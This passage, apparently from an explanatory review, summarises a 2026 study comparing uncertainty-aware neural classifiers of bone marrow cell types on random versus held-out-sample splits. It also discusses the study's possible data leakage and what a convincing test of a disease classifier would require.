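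*Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler, August 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its classifiers sorted 28,214 bone marrow cells into four types. The cells came from ten donors and four laboratories, in 13 samples, each from one donor and one laboratory. The classifiers used a 20-number embedding from Liam, an autoencoder trained to remove donor and laboratory effects while keeping biological differences.

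The team compared three kinds of neural network that estimate their own uncertainty. They first split the cells at random, then held out five of the 13 samples, one whole sample at a time. The table shows averages over the five tests.

| Classifier | Accuracy, random splits | Accuracy, held-out samples | Range across held-out samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.983–0.998 |
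| Bayesian network | 0.988 | 0.986 | 0.977–0.996 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.982–0.997 |

Accuracy barely changed, and Saran and colleagues conclude that the classifiers found no donor effect to exploit in the embedding. Random splits did not inflate accuracy for this task. However, the test was easier than it sounds, because the training data always included other samples from the same laboratory. The sample names suggest that in four of the five tests it also included the same donor's cells from a different laboratory. In the remaining test, the classifiers had not been trained on the donor's cells, and accuracy was still 0.988 to 0.991. The team also reports generating the embedding only once, so Liam's own training probably included the held-out cells.

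The result is also weak evidence about diagnosis. The samples offered a possible shortcut because their proportions of cell types varied, with one type making up 47% of the selected cells in one sample and 2% in another. But these cell types differ so much in gene expression that a classifier would gain little from using the shortcut. The team also didn't test the same classifiers on data without batch removal, so the embedding may not explain the result. A convincing test for a disease classifier would retrain the embedding without each held-out hospital and compare the results with those of a plain classifier on the same splits.
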